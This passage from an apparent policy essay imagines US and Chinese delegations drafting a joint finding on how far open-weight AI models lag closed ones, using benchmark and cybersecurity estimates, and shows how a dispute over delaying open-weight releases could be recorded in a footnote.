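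Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

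The estimates of three months and six to seven months do not contradict each other, because they cover different abilities and dates. Their average would not describe any particular ability. The estimates also do not measure the gap between the two countries, since both leave out unreleased models and Ergo is American.

A lag in months also may not show how much a model can do. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 74 percent as long as the leader's. If it doubles every four months, that falls to about 59 percent. These figures are only rough, because neither Raschka nor Epoch AI was measuring task length.

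The two delegations might sign this finding:

> "On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. In cybersecurity, an October 2026 estimate put the lag at six to seven months. These figures come from different tests and should not be averaged. They do not cover unreleased models or measure how much harm any model could cause. This finding expires on 3 March 2027."

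The finding doesn't require either government to change its policy, and both could use it. American officials could point to an American lead, especially in cybersecurity, while Chinese officials could point out how small the lead was on general tests.

The delegates would still argue over the wording. The American delegation might resist the three-month figure if critics at home were likely to cite it as proof that chip controls had failed. The Chinese delegation might want to drop the cybersecurity sentence, since Bessent had just linked Chinese models to cyberattacks. If the shared tests gave a different number, that number should replace both estimates. Otherwise the delegates could keep both figures and name their sources in an annex.

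Now suppose that the American delegation wants to add a sentence on policy:

> "Governments should delay the release of open-weight models with advanced cyber capabilities until independent evaluators have tested them."

The argument for it is that users who have the weights can remove a developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. China would probably object. Almost all its models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect it to see pressure on open models as a hidden attempt to restrain its industry. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the Chinese government has also treated calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold the country back.

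The American government might not support the sentence either. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models, and Trump opposes global regulation. The invented American position is only one possibility, and real delegations could take positions as surprising as the 1958 votes on India's draft.

The Chinese delegation might answer with a proposal that closed models be open to foreign testers, which Washington would reject. The delegates could then adopt a sentence that describes the trade-off and leaves the decision to governments, much like paragraph 54:

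> Publishing a model's weights makes independent testing easier, but it also makes the developer's safeguards harder to maintain. This assessment does not address decisions about release.

The footnote would record what each side had wanted:

> "The United States proposed that governments delay the release of open-weight models with advanced cyber capabilities until independent evaluators have tested them. China opposed this because it would burden only open models. China proposed that developers of closed models give evaluators from both countries equal access, which the United States opposed on security grounds. Both delegations accept the finding on the lag."

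The last sentence of the footnote keeps the dispute about release separate from the measurement. If in February a new model narrowed the cybersecurity lag to two months, the delegates could replace the finding in March without either side having to withdraw its position in the footnote.
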